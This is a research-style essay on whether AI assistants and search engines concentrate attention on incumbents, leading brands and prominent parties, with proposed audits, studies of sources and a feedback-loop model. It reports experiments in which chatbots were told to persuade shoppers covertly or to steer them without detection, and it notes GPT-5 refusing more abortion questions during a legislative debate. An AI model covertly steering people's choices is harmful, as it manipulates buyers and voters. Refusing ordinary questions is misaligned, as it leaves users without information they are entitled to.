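Incumbents usually have more money and press coverage than their challengers, and nearly all belong to a major party. If assistants mention incumbents more, any of these could be the reason. A good test would need closely matched races, a complete list of names from the official ballot, and a stage where the assistant has equal information about every candidate.

The matched races would come from David Lee's method of comparing districts that a party barely won with districts it barely lost. In the next election, the party's candidate is usually an incumbent in the districts it won and a challenger in those it lost.

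After the ballots are final, the researchers would ask the assistants who is running in each district and check the answers against the ballot. They would record which names are missing, the order of the rest, and whether the list is labeled as partial. The label matters when there are 61 candidates, because a voter who reads "ten of the 61 candidates are" won't conclude that there are only ten.

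Next, researchers would give the assistants the whole ballot in random order, with an official statement of equal length from each candidate, and ask which candidate best fits a voter with certain views. They would do this once with the real names and once with invented ones. TRACE, the software that Hagar (2026) presents in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, could run this stage. It lets researchers fix in advance what a model's search returns, change one component at a time and repeat every run. Hagar used it to run 3,000 trials on the midterms, but measured how a user's stored memories affect which news sources models cite, not which candidates they name.

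The table shows made-up results for the chosen party's candidates.

| Measure | Districts the party barely won | Districts it barely lost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named when a voter asks who is running | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| Recommended, with equal statements and real names | 54% | 50% | 4 points |
| Recommended, with equal statements and invented names | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

Here, holding the seat raises a candidate's chance of being named by 15 percentage points. When the assistant has the same information about every candidate, that advantage falls to 4 points. The remaining advantage disappears when the candidates are given invented names, so it comes from what the model has learned about the real ones. The researchers could also add the word "incumbent" beside an invented name to see whether the 4-point advantage returns, which would mean that the model favours incumbency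 itself.

With one answer per race, such a test would need about 70 districts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point gap. The US House has only 435 seats, and few of them are close, but state legislatures have more than 7,000. An assistant's answer might also matter most in state legislative races, since many voters have never heard of either candidate.

Third-party and independent candidates need a different comparison, because they rarely come close to winning. Researchers could check whether assistants name them as often as major-party candidates on the same ballots who received about as much local news coverage. The amount of coverage would explain most of the omissions if assistants named both groups equally often, but it could not be the whole explanation if they named third-party and independent candidates less often.

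The researchers would also have to question the assistants about both groups of districts on the same days. Metaxa and Engler, whose AI Watchman project repeats its questions every week, saw GPT-5 refuse more questions about abortion while Texas was debating a bill on abortion medication, then return to normal a week later. If a change like that happened after the researchers had tested one group of districts but not the other, they could easily mistake it for an advantage for incumbents.

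## Whether assistants concentrate attention more than search engines

Assistants don't clearly favour prominent names more than search engines do. In an audit before two elections in 2024, Google's results differed more from polls, past votes and media coverage than ChatGPT's answers did. Researchers who study shopping have mostly compared the websites that ordinary search and AI search rely on. AI search uses slightly less popular websites, but it doesn't necessarily recommend less popular brands.

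### The earlier dispute about search engines

Researchers had a similar argument about Google twenty years ago. Google ranked pages largely by PageRank, a score that rises when many other pages link to a page, especially if those pages are heavily linked themselves. Critics feared that people would find the most-linked pages through search, link to them from their own websites, and so push them even higher in the results. They called the outcome "Googlearchy", the rule of the most heavily linked.

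For *Voice, Equality, and the Internet*, the political scientist Matthew Hindman and two computer scientists measured how unequally links were distributed among websites. For each of six topics, such as gun control and the death penalty, they took 200 prominent sites from Google's results and 200 from Yahoo's directory. They followed links three steps out from each list, downloaded about three million pages, and used software to pick out the pages on each topic. In nine of the 12 resulting collections, ten sites received more than half of the links. In one collection on the US presidency, a single site received 53%.

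Links are a good guide to which sites have the biggest audiences, but a poor one for comparing smaller sites. In separate data from 60,000 internet users, the correlation between links and visits was 0.70 for all sites, but only 0.12 without the 500 most visited.

For *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, Cho and Roy (2004) downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and counted the links to 7.8 million pages. The 20% of pages that started with the most links received more than 70% of the new links, while the bottom 60% received almost none. However, links to the second 20% grew by a larger percentage than links to the top 20%, so the top group's lead over the second shrank in relative terms.

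These data couldn't show how much of the pattern came from search engines, so Cho and Roy built a model. They started with two measurements:

1. Clicks on a search result are proportional to rank^(−3/2), where the top result has rank 1.
2. A page's rank is proportional to popularity^(−3/2), where popularity is its PageRank.

Combining these makes visits from search proportional to popularity^(9/4). If people only followed links, visits would be proportional to popularity, so a page nine times as popular as another would get nine times as many visits. With search, it would get about 140 times as many. In the model, a new page that everyone liked took 66 times as long to become popular when people found pages only through search.

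Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006), in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, tested this prediction on 28,164 websites. They took link counts from Yahoo and traffic from Alexa, which recorded the sites visited by users of its browser toolbar. Over much of the range, traffic was roughly proportional to links^0.8. The table shows what each exponent implies for a site with ten times as many links as another.

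| How people find sites | Exponent | Difference in traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Only by search, with Cho and Roy's measurements | 2.25 | 178 times |
| Only by search, with Fortunato and colleagues' measurements | 1.8 | 63 times |
| Only by following links | 1 | 10 times |
| Observed traffic | 0.8 | 6 times |

Fortunato and colleagues' explanation is that people search for many different things. A page about a rare orchid disease may be obscure on the web as a whole but still come first among the few pages that match a search for that disease. An earlier version of the paper, *The egalitarian effect of search engines* (Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues, 2006), calculates how strong this effect could be. If each search matches one page in a thousand, the thousand most-linked pages all have about the same chance of a click. When the researchers simulated searches that matched realistic numbers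 of pages, their model closely reproduced the observed traffic.

Their calculation assumes that a popular page is no more likely than an obscure one to match a search. This is doubtful for firms, since a large sportswear brand's products are relevant to far more searches than a padel racket maker's. The traffic data also included visits that didn't come from search, and a single snapshot can't show how long a new site takes to find an audience.

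The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cho and Roy's model describes people who all type the same query, such as "XML", and always see the same pages in the same order, whereas Fortunato and colleagues averaged over all queries. Hindman's team found concentration within single topics, which can occur even if different sites lead on different topics. McCullagh's *Jakob Nielsen on "media consolidation"* (2003) reproduces a reply to Hindman by Nielsen, a web usability expert, who searched Google for seven topics and found 59 different sites among the 70 first-page results.

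Hindman pointed out that Cho and Roy disagreed with Fortunato's team only about whether search engines made inequality in links and traffic slightly better or worse. Nobody disputed that both were very unequal. Similarly, assistants could spread attention a little more evenly than search engines and still leave most firms with almost none.

### Parties in search results and in answers

Damião and colleagues compared search engines with assistants in the week before both the European Parliament election of June 2024 and the US presidential election that November. They programmed browsers to type neutral queries, such as "european parliament parties", into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo from five European countries and 15 American counties. They put similar questions to Microsoft's Copilot, which could search the web, and to ChatGPT, which could not. In all, they collected about 4,360 pages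 of search results and 205 assistant answers.

In Europe, the radical right's share of mentions on Google was 32 percentage points higher than its share of seats after the 2019 election, 30 points higher than its share in polls and 17 points higher than its share of media coverage. Results from the other three search engines were similarly skewed toward the radical right. On Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, it received more mentions than all other political families combined.

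The assistants were more balanced than Google. Google added to an imbalance towards the radical right that already existed in the news, while ChatGPT's mentions were roughly in line with media coverage. Copilot did not mention the radical right more than every other party family. A voter who switched from Google to ChatGPT in June 2024 would therefore probably have seen less of the radical right.

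Google mentioned the mainstream right less than all three baselines would predict, and the mainstream left less than past results and media coverage would predict. This pattern, like ChatGPT's, doesn't fit the idea that these systems simply favour the largest parties.

Damião and colleagues can't say why Google's tilt was so strong. People may search for radical-right parties or click on stories about them more often, perhaps because Google shows them these parties, which would be the same kind of loop that critics of PageRank feared. Some parties may be better at getting their pages to rank highly. The researchers did not measure tone, so many of the mentions could come from critical news stories.

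In the United States, Google gave the two parties similar visibility, but 83% of the issues in its results were ones that mattered more to Republican voters. Excluding the economy, which mattered to almost everyone, the share was 62%. ChatGPT and Copilot mentioned issues roughly in proportion to their importance to the public.

The evidence about assistants is thin. The 128 European answers amount to about 13 per assistant per country, and the assistants refused some of the questions. The ChatGPT model tested was GPT-4o, which is now old, and current assistants often search the web. An assistant that relies on Google-style results could reproduce their bias.

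The method may also have made the assistants look more balanced than they were. The researchers counted names only in the headlines and web addresses of search results, but they counted names in the full text of assistants' answers. A headline usually has room for one or two parties, while an answer to "What are the European Parliament parties?" can list them all. A fairer comparison would also count names in the pages that people open from the results.

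The audit also excluded new parties, because Damião and colleagues counted only parties that had seats in the European Parliament between 2019 and 2024. A party that first won seats in June 2024 was not in the data, however often Google or ChatGPT named it.

### Which websites AI search uses

Search engines and assistants have become harder to tell apart since 2024, because Google now puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its ordinary results. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, found these summaries for 51.5% of a representative set of real queries. In December 2025, they ran 11,500 queries of various kinds and compared the sources in Google's ordinary results, its AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured the sources' popularity with Tranco, a website ranking designed for research.

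| | Ordinary Google results | AI Overviews | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of sources | 8.75 | 9.24 | 9.68 |
| Sources from the 1,000 most popular sites | 37.8% | 36.5% | 27.9% |
| First source from one of those sites | 52.7% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| Overlap between two runs of the same query | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.46 |

AI search used less popular sites than ordinary search, especially as its first source, which matters because an AI Overview shows only three sources until the user asks for more. Both AI systems also drew on more distinct sites overall. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller difference in popularity. In its 4,706 queries, 38% of the sites in ordinary results were among the 1,000 most visited, compared with 34% for AI Overviews and 35% for GPT-4o when it could choose whether to search.

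AI search also reaches sites that few people would find through ordinary search. Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% of the sites in AI Overviews were missing from Google's first ten results and 27% from its first hundred. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites a larger audit, of a different set of 55,393 queries, in which nearly 30% of the sites were missing from Google's first page.

The last row of the table uses Jaccard similarity, the number of sources two lists share divided by the number of distinct sources across both. It is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they share nothing. Between AI Overviews and ordinary results, it averaged 0.18, so two lists of nine sources would share about three. For product queries, it was between 0.08 and 0.12.

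Ordinary search engines also disagree, so the fact that AI systems use different sources from them doesn't by itself show that AI has changed who gets seen. On a sample of 100 queries, Google's ordinary results overlapped less with Bing's than with either AI system's. But most people used only Google, so Bing's different results did little to help sites that Google ranked low.

Two systems can also cite different pages for each question and still rely on many of the same large sites overall. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) reports that AI Overviews and ordinary Google results shared 68% of their 100 most cited sites, while OpenAI's search model shared about a quarter of its top 100 with either. Wikipedia was the most cited site in all three, appearing for 81% of queries in ordinary results, 49% in OpenAI's model and 28% in AI Overviews.

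Small firms don't necessarily benefit when large websites lose citations. Gemini didn't cite Yelp or Tripadvisor, because both opted out of its answers by blocking the crawler Google provides for that purpose. Both sites still appear in ordinary search, so a café with dozens of Tripadvisor reviews and no website of its own could be easy to find on Google but almost impossible to find through Gemini. AI Overviews cited Google's own sites, google.com and YouTube, more often than ordinary results did.

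AI assistants may also give less weight than search engines to a company's own website. This could put start-ups at a disadvantage, because they have to wait for other people to review their products. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) compared Google with a version of GPT that could search the web. In one set of car searches, 69.1% of GPT's sources were independent reviews and other third-party pages, 30.9% were brands' own sites, and none were social media. For software, Google favoured vendors' own sites, while GPT favoured third-party evaluations.

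*Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that AI answers about niche products drew repeatedly on the same review sites and discussion threads. Distinct sites made up 68.6% of their sources, compared with 74.2% for popular products. If only two or three reviewers cover a small market, the firms they leave out may also be missing from assistants' answers.

The shift towards less popular sites doesn't hold for every subject. When Grossman and colleagues asked what members of the US Congress and the runners-up in their elections were known for, AI Overviews cited The New York Times, Politico and AP News more often than ordinary search results did. Gemini relied more on the fan site Fandom and on Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia. Both cited government sites such as congress.gov less often. Those sites give every sitting member a page, whereas national newspapers write far more about some members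 than others.

### More sources, the same names

An assistant can draw on a wider range of websites than a search engine and still recommend the same few firms. Suppose Google's results for motorbike insurance lead to five comparison sites that each list the same 20 insurers, while an assistant consults ten little-known blogs that all recommend the same three large insurers. The assistant has used more varied and less popular sources, but its user sees 3 names instead of 20. Conversely, a single Wikipedia page can name all the candidates in a race.

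In the audit by Monaco and colleagues, assistants favoured popular brands just as much overall with web search turned on, even though search gave them new pages to draw on. This is the best available sign that new sources don't automatically lead to new names in the answers. But the audit compared assistants with and without search, not assistants with Google.

Readers also see the names in an answer far more often than they open its sources. *User First Intelligence* cites a 2025 study by Chapekis and Lieb, which found that people clicked a link in an AI summary on only 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. A niche blog cited as a source may influence the answer but get almost no visitors from it, so few readers see the other firms the blog mentions.

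None of these comparisons of sources counted the firms that people would come across. Researchers could do this by putting the same shopping questions to Google and to several assistants. For Google, they would list every firm named in the results and on the linked pages, giving more weight to the pages people are more likely to open. For the assistants, they would list the firms named in the answers. They could then calculate the share of attention that the ten most popular firms get from each. Until somebody does this, we can't say whether a switch from Google to assistants helps or hurts small firms overall.

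### Ten links and three names

Most people already ignore the lower search results, so a shorter list may take away less attention than it seems to. If clicks fall with rank as Cho and Roy assumed, the first of ten results gets 50% of the clicks and the first three together get 77%. If an assistant named only those three, the other seven would lose the remaining 23%. This is a small part of the total, but the firm in seventh place would lose all of the 2.7% it had.

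The loss is larger if the search links lead to lists of firms. Many results for a shopping query are reviews or comparison sites that name a dozen firms, so someone who opens two of them may see more firms than an assistant would name in several answers. A results page also clearly shows that there are other options, whereas an answer with three names may look complete.

On the other hand, assistants' lists can change from one user to the next. If an assistant picked three of the ten firms at random each time, each firm would appear in 30% of answers, so users as a group would see all ten even though each user saw only three. The firm ranked seventh on Google would be much better off than it was there.

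Sources vary more in AI search than in ordinary search, as the table shows, and the difference grows with time. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after two months, 18% of the pages in AI Overviews were the same, compared with 45% in ordinary results. But the names recommended can stay the same while the sources change, and how much the names vary seems to depend on the market. The drill lists in Malthouse and colleagues' study always contained the same five brands, whereas recommendations of cafés in Bali were spread widely. Short lists therefore harm small firms most in markets like the drill market, where every user gets the same names.

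### Longer and more specific questions

According to Fortunato and colleagues' explanation, specific searches reduced the advantage of popular websites. Assistants could therefore help small firms, because people can describe their needs to an assistant in more detail than they usually type into a search box.

Whether a firm appears can depend more on the detail in the question than on the length of the list. Suppose 100 firms insure motorbikes, a specialist in vintage bikes is the 60th most popular, and both search engines and assistants list popular firms first. Someone who asks for the best motorbike insurance won't see the specialist among a search engine's ten links or an assistant's three names. Then someone asks for cover for a 1975 bike ridden only in summer. If four firms offer this and the specialist is the third most popular of them, it will appear even on the assistant's list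 of three.

The effect was much weaker in Monaco and colleagues' audit than in this example. But the audit described the buyer's budget, experience and stage of life, which rule out few firms. A request for vintage cover rules out nearly all firms, so it might help a specialist more than those descriptions did.

The assistant also has to include the user's details in its own search. If a user mentions a 1975 bike and the assistant searches only for "best motorbike insurers", the results will favour the same firms as before. Even when the search includes the details, the specialist needs a page on its own site or someone else's that says it covers vintage bikes. Detail alone wasn't enough for L.L.Bean, which models rarely listed even when prompts described hikers' needs at length.

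People can type long questions into Google too, but they are then more likely to get an AI answer. Grossman and colleagues found AI Overviews for 94.6% of complex questions taken from Reddit and 17.4% of short product searches from Amazon. Google therefore now often uses AI to answer the specific questions that gave obscure websites their best chance in ordinary search.

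## When skewed answers become lasting advantage

Skewed answers don't entrench anyone by themselves. Suppose assistants recommend one insurer to half of the motorbike owners who ask, when a third would be right. The insurer gains customers only if people act on the advice, and it may lose them again when a new model recommends another firm. Its lead becomes entrenched only if the extra customers cause assistants to recommend it more, so that it stays ahead of a rival that is as good or better. Researchers have a fair amount of evidence that answers affect what people look at and choose, but almost none that those choices affect later answers.

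### Search rankings and undecided voters

The best-known experiments on this question used search engines. In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five randomised experiments, with 4,556 participants in the United States and India, on whether biased search results could change the preferences of undecided voters. According to AcaWiki's *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, Americans in the first four experiments read about candidates in an Australian election, while the fifth took place in India during an election there.

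*The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same series, summarises the result as a shift in the preferences of 20% to 80% of undecided voters. This can mislead, because Epstein usually measures the percentage increase in the number of people who choose the favoured side, not the percentage of people who switch. In an experiment on whether AI is useful or dangerous, reported by Epstein and Li (2024) in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, 246 people saw biased results. Of these, 124 chose the favoured view beforehand and 155 afterwards. That is a 25% increase, but the net change of 31 people is only 12.6% of the group. Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, contrasts the original abstract, which reported shifts of 20% or more, with Epstein's articles and interviews, which cited 80% for some demographic groups.

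Later experiments found the effect again. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018) found a shift of 39.0% when they repeated the test as part of a study with 3,600 people in 39 countries. Epstein and Li found shifts of 17.8% to 30.9% on three topics unrelated to elections, among people without strong opinions. Repetition seems to strengthen the effect. In *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, the shift grew from 14.3% after one set of biased results to 22.6% after three. Epstein worked on both replications, so similar results from independent teams would be more convincing.

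These findings apply best to people who know little about a choice and consult a single source. Someone who asks an assistant about a state legislative race may be in that position, but voters in a national election also hear from friends, campaigns and the news. The experimenters also changed which arguments people read first by putting pages that favored one side at the top, whereas an assistant that only leaves out a candidate doesn't argue for anyone.

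### What shoppers do after an answer

Two studies of real browsing suggest that people look up the brands assistants recommend. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) linked people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to the web pages they visited afterwards. For people who had shown no recent interest in the recommended brand, the table compares the week after the answer with earlier weeks.

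| What people did | Earlier weeks | Week after a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Searched Google for the brand | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| Visited the brand's website | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| Visited the brand's page at a retailer | 0.8% | 1.8% |

Competing brands left out of the same answers gained far less. In searches, for example, they gained 0.6 percentage points, while recommended brands gained more than 4 and brands mentioned in passing gained 1.8.

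The increase was about the same for more and less familiar brands, with familiarity measured by Wikipedia page views. If that holds generally, people's reactions neither add to a skew in the answers nor correct it. However, all the brands in the study were fairly well known, and a recommendation might help an unknown start-up either more or less than it helped them.

The follow-up study, *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026), tracked individual products at twenty large retailers. Among people who hadn't visited the store that week, visits to a named product within a day rose from 0.02 to 2.07 per 100 answers. When these people opened a product page there, they viewed a product from their own answer on 44% of days. When the researchers substituted somebody else's answer to a similar request, the share fell to 1.5%. Visits to products that the answer had not named also became more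 common. They followed 1.4 of every 100 answers in earlier weeks and between 2.6 and 3.5 afterwards, so a recommendation can bring some attention to a product's competitors too.

Iannelli and Ai both work for Scrunch AI, which sells measurements of how consumers use assistants. They saw visits but not purchases, and some people may already have favoured a product before they asked. They say that randomising which of several suitable products an assistant names would settle cause and effect.

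We can't tell from chat records how often people buy what an assistant recommends. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, examined 67 conversations about buying something and found none in which the user later reported a purchase. Most users stopped writing. Tannenbaum also cites a July 2026 survey in which 57.5% of Americans who used AI at least occasionally said they had bought something because a chatbot recommended it. That figure covers every conversation a person has ever had, so the rate per conversation could be much lower. If each conversation had a 2% chance of leading to a purchase, someone who had 42 conversations would have a 57% chance of making at least one.

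### Naming compared with persuading

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a randomised shopping experiment that separates the effect of listing a product first from the effect of arguing for it. In the experiment, 2,012 people each chose an e-book to keep. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick one 20% of the time.

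| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search, placed near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, listed first with a neutral description | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a "Sponsored" label and a warning | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |

Listing a book first in the chat had a small effect, which did not differ significantly from the effect of placement in ordinary search. Instructing the assistant to persuade had a much larger effect. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), an experiment with GPT-4, also found that deliberate steering had a large effect. It estimates that about 36% of participants would have chosen a different product if the assistant had steered them the other way.

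Ordinary recommendations probably fall between a neutral list and a sales pitch, and where they fall depends on the assistant. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found that ChatGPT stated a personal preference, like the one in the paper's title, in 79% of answers that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI Overviews. A skew in ChatGPT's answers may therefore affect sales more than the same skew in Gemini's.

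Advice doesn't always change behaviour, even when people like it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with a person, and some with no one. Neither kind of advice changed what people decided. This result may not apply to choosing an insurer, though, because most people already have a sense of how generous they are, while a shopper may have no opinion about insurers.

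In experiments before the 2024 US election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, David Rand and colleagues randomly assigned voters to chatbots that argued for one of the two main candidates. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that the chatbots slightly strengthened the views of people who already supported the candidate and had a stronger effect on opponents. Arguments about policy worked better than arguments about personality. The participants, 2,306 of them in the United States, knew the chatbot would try to persuade them.

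This is weak evidence about the effect of an assistant naming one candidate and not another. The chatbots had instructions to advocate, and in the test of nineteen models that Metaxa and Engler describe, extra training and prompting made models significantly more persuasive. An assistant without such a goal might influence people less. But everyone in Rand's US experiment had heard of both Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Leaving a little-known candidate out of an answer could matter more than any argument, because voters can't choose someone they don't know is running. Researchers would have to test omission directly by randomising which names appear in a list.

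Voters who use assistants may still end up better informed. Luettgau and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Metaxa and Engler summarise, found that using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral improved political knowledge as much as using Google. The experiment covered issues such as immigration, climate change and criminal justice, so we can't tell from it whether people also learned who was on the ballot. But it is evidence against the idea that voters who switch from Google to an assistant generally become less informed.

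### A simple model of the loop

The following model is our own illustration, not a published result. An incumbent firm with a share s of the market faces one rival. In each round, a fraction a of buyers follow an assistant's recommendation. The others judge for themselves, and a fraction q of them choose the incumbent, so q is the share it would earn on merit. The number g is how strongly the answers amplify prominence. The incumbent's next share is:

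next share = (1 − a)q + a × s^g / (s^g + (1 − s)^g)

Suppose one firm has four times its rival's share. If g is 1, assistants recommend it four times as often as the rival. If g is 2, they recommend it 16 times as often, and if g is 0.5, only twice as often.

When g is 2, assistants recommend an incumbent that starts with 60% of the market in 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 69% of answers. If the incumbent merits only 40% of the market and 30% of buyers follow the assistants, its next share is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 69%, or about 49%. The table continues this calculation and compares it with a market where 80% of buyers follow them.

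| Round | Incumbent's share if a = 0.3 | Incumbent's share if a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 49% | 63% |
| 2 | 42% | 68% |
| 3 | 38% | 73% |
| 4 | 36% | 79% |
| 5 | 35% | 83% |
| Long run | 35% | 86% |

When 30% of buyers rely on assistants, the incumbent loses its lead in the first round and ends up with slightly less than it merits, because the assistants then amplify the rival's lead. When 80% rely on them, the incumbent ends up with most of the market despite being the weaker firm, but only because it started ahead. With the same values of a, g and q but a starting share below about 53%, it would fall to 9%. This dependence on the starting point distinguishes entrenchment from a skew. If assistants favoured the incumbent by a fixed amount, whatever its current share, its final share would be the same from any starting point.

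Whether a lead lasts depends on a × g. Near an even split, a firm that gains one percentage point of the market gains about g points of the recommendations. Only a fraction a of buyers follow the recommendations, so the extra point of market share brings back a × g points in the next round. If a × g is less than 1, an undeserved lead shrinks. Two lasting outcomes, one with each firm ahead, are possible only if a × g is above 1. If some buyers judge for themselves, a is below 1, so there is no lock-in when g is 1 or less.

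Even a value above 1 doesn't guarantee lock-in, because the rival may be so much better that it wins anyway. If a is 0.65 and g is 2, a × g is 1.3, but the incumbent in the example still falls to about 16%. It loses only one point in the first round and takes six rounds to drop below half. A round lasts as long as it takes for a change in sales to affect the answers, which might be weeks for an assistant that searches the web and a year for one that relies on its training. Researchers who followed this market for two or three rounds could easily mistake the slow decline for entrenchment.

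The model leaves out ways in which an advantage from skewed answers can last even if the assistants later become neutral. It treats merit as fixed, but a firm can spend its extra revenue on a better product. In an election, a skew that moves one point of the vote could decide a close race, and David Lee's estimate suggests that the winning party would then have an advantage of about eight points in the next election.

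### How large are reliance and amplification?

In most markets, people probably still rely on assistants too little for this loop to protect a clearly weaker firm. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) reports that 6% of users of Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform, had started at least one chat with its assistant by July 2025. Some of them surely ignored the advice, but other users may have asked ChatGPT or another assistant instead, and use has probably grown since. If a were 6%, lock-in would require g to be above 17.

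Suppose assistants went further and recommended only the market leader. If 6% of buyers followed them, the leader would get all of that 6% and its merit share of the other 94%. To keep half the market, it would need to merit at least 47%. Assistants could therefore keep it ahead of a slightly better rival but not a much better one. An incumbent that merits 40% would keep half the market only if at least one buyer in six followed the assistants.

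The evidence on g is mixed. In Monaco and colleagues' audit, a 240-fold gap in Google searches came with a roughly fivefold gap in mentions, or a g of about 0.3. That is far too low for lock-in, but the estimate leaves out the firms that assistants rarely or never named. The lists of cordless drills always contained the same five brands, so amplification was extreme at the edge of the list, regardless of its strength among the five. A single value of g may hide this. A firm just outside the list could gain a lot by getting onto it, while a firm already on it gains little by becoming more famous.

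Assistants don't always choose the market leader when they have to pick one brand. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, then to recommend one and say which they would pick. In 26 categories, the brand that models most often picked differed from the one they most often named. For example, they most often named Nike but most often picked Brooks, and the same happened with Google and DuckDuckGo. When a model's recommendations included the brand it had named by default, it picked that brand 37% of the time, not much more than the 30% expected from a random choice.

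To measure a, researchers would need to know how many purchases or votes follow a conversation with an assistant, and how many of those would have gone elsewhere if it had recommended something else. The randomised test that Iannelli and Ai propose would supply the second figure if it also recorded purchases. To measure g, researchers could compare ratios of recommendations with ratios of sales across every firm in a market, including those that assistants never mention. They would then have to check whether firms get more recommendations after their sales rise, because good products could cause both high sales and frequent recommendations without any loop.

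### What breaks the loop

A new model can favour different brands even when the market has not changed. Parikh compared versions of three open models from successive stages of training. Preference training raised the probability that a model chose the brand it would eventually pick over the default brand by 11 to 24 percentage points. The training data contained almost no comparisons of brands. In 260,000 pairs of answers for one family of models, the preferred answer named one of the eventual picks only three times. A developer could therefore disrupt or create a firm's lead by changing training examples that have nothing to do with the firm.

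News, advertising and word of mouth work mainly through people who don't ask an assistant. In the model, they keep *a* low and let buyers notice when a rival is better. Tisza, for example, won although assistants rarely matched the party to its own views. Advertising can also help a newcomer reach buyers without an assistant, though Malthouse and colleagues found little sign that it directly leads assistants to recommend a firm.

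Better products can also break the loop through the assistants. Chu and Hou found that a slightly better rating can be enough for an unknown brand to beat a famous one. A newcomer with a better product could therefore overtake an incumbent even if everyone followed an assistant, as long as it got onto the list and its ratings reflected its quality.

Rival assistants weaken the loop if they favour different firms. In Żatuchin's study of five industries, all three systems named the same brand most often for 57% of questions in February 2026 and 61% in September. They would have agreed on about 6% if each had named its usual brands regardless of the question. This overlap limits how far the assistants offset each other's skew, but a firm that one neglects still has a reasonable chance with another. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) found that the websites people visit from ChatGPT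 are more varied overall than those they visit from Google. But among households that clicked at least five links from each, individual households' visits were more concentrated from ChatGPT than from Google, which suggests that different households return to different sites.

### What strengthens the loop

The loop is stronger when everyone gets the same short list. In Parikh's tests, the most common brand in a category accounted for 60% to 76% of all models' answers, depending on how he phrased the question. Web search might bring in other names, but Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 42 questions without searching when Parikh made search available.

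Shoppers may not notice that their choices are becoming more alike. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) simulated ordinary recommendation software that learns from purchases and influences later ones. Individual shoppers bought a wider range of products, while total sales became more concentrated. Both can happen if the software recommends the same few products to many people who haven't bought them before.

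AI-written text could carry one model's recommendations into the training data of later models. If thousands of blogs publish a model's list of the five best cordless drill brands, those brands will appear even more often in that data. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) classified about 10% of the websites in a sample of Bing results as mostly AI-written, compared with 4% in a broader sample of the web. It found no sign that Bing ranked these sites lower, so they can also influence assistants that search the web.

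This text may not push later models towards whatever the biggest developer's model recommends. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) studied eight open models that learned from one another's writing. When one model supplied most of the text, it affected the speed of the others' drift more than the direction. The experiment was about text in general, so results for brand names could differ.

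This kind of loop may run fastest in programming, because later models can learn from the code that assistants suggest. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) cites a finding that NumPy, an established library for numerical work, appeared in up to 48% of completions even when alternatives might have been more suitable. The paper treats the loop as a hypothesis.

Shopping agents could raise both a and g. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) distinguishes assistants that offer the shopper a shortlist from agents that make the choice themselves. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping can already fill a cart and make routine purchases. When an agent buys, its first choice gets the sale and the second and third names on the list get nothing. The shopper also doesn't see the alternatives, so there is none of the browsing that Iannelli and Ai observed after people reached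 a store. In an experiment with 348 people, reported in *The Basic B\*\*\* Effect* (2025), having agents choose films, books and podcasts on people's behalf made the choices less distinctive and less diverse.

### Following shares over time

No published study seems to have tracked assistants' recommendations together with sales or votes for long enough to detect a feedback loop. Monaco and colleagues describe a "rich-get-richer" dynamic, but they collected the assistants' answers on a single day. *LLM Biases* (2026) derives a similar effect from theory, and *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) raises the possibility that recommended companies attract investment, become more visible and are then recommended more often, but neither paper measured such an effect over time.

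Two studies tracked only the answers and found them stable. The brand shares Żatuchin measured in February and September 2026 had a rank correlation of 0.994. The same brand led each of the five industries both times, and concentration didn't rise (the average Gini coefficient was 0.303 in February and 0.297 in September). *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026), whose author founded the vendor Rankfor.AI, used earlier answers to predict which of 12 brands Gemini 3.1 Pro would mention in response to 54 buyers' questions. The predictions were almost as accurate after seven weeks as at the start.

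This stability isn't evidence of entrenchment. Two of Żatuchin's three systems answered without searching the web, and he used the same models both times, so new sales could not have affected their answers. Perplexity did search the web, and its most frequently named brand was the same in both rounds for only 74% of questions, compared with 86% for GPT-5.2 and 92% for Gemini. Without sales figures, we can't tell whether Perplexity's changes followed the market.

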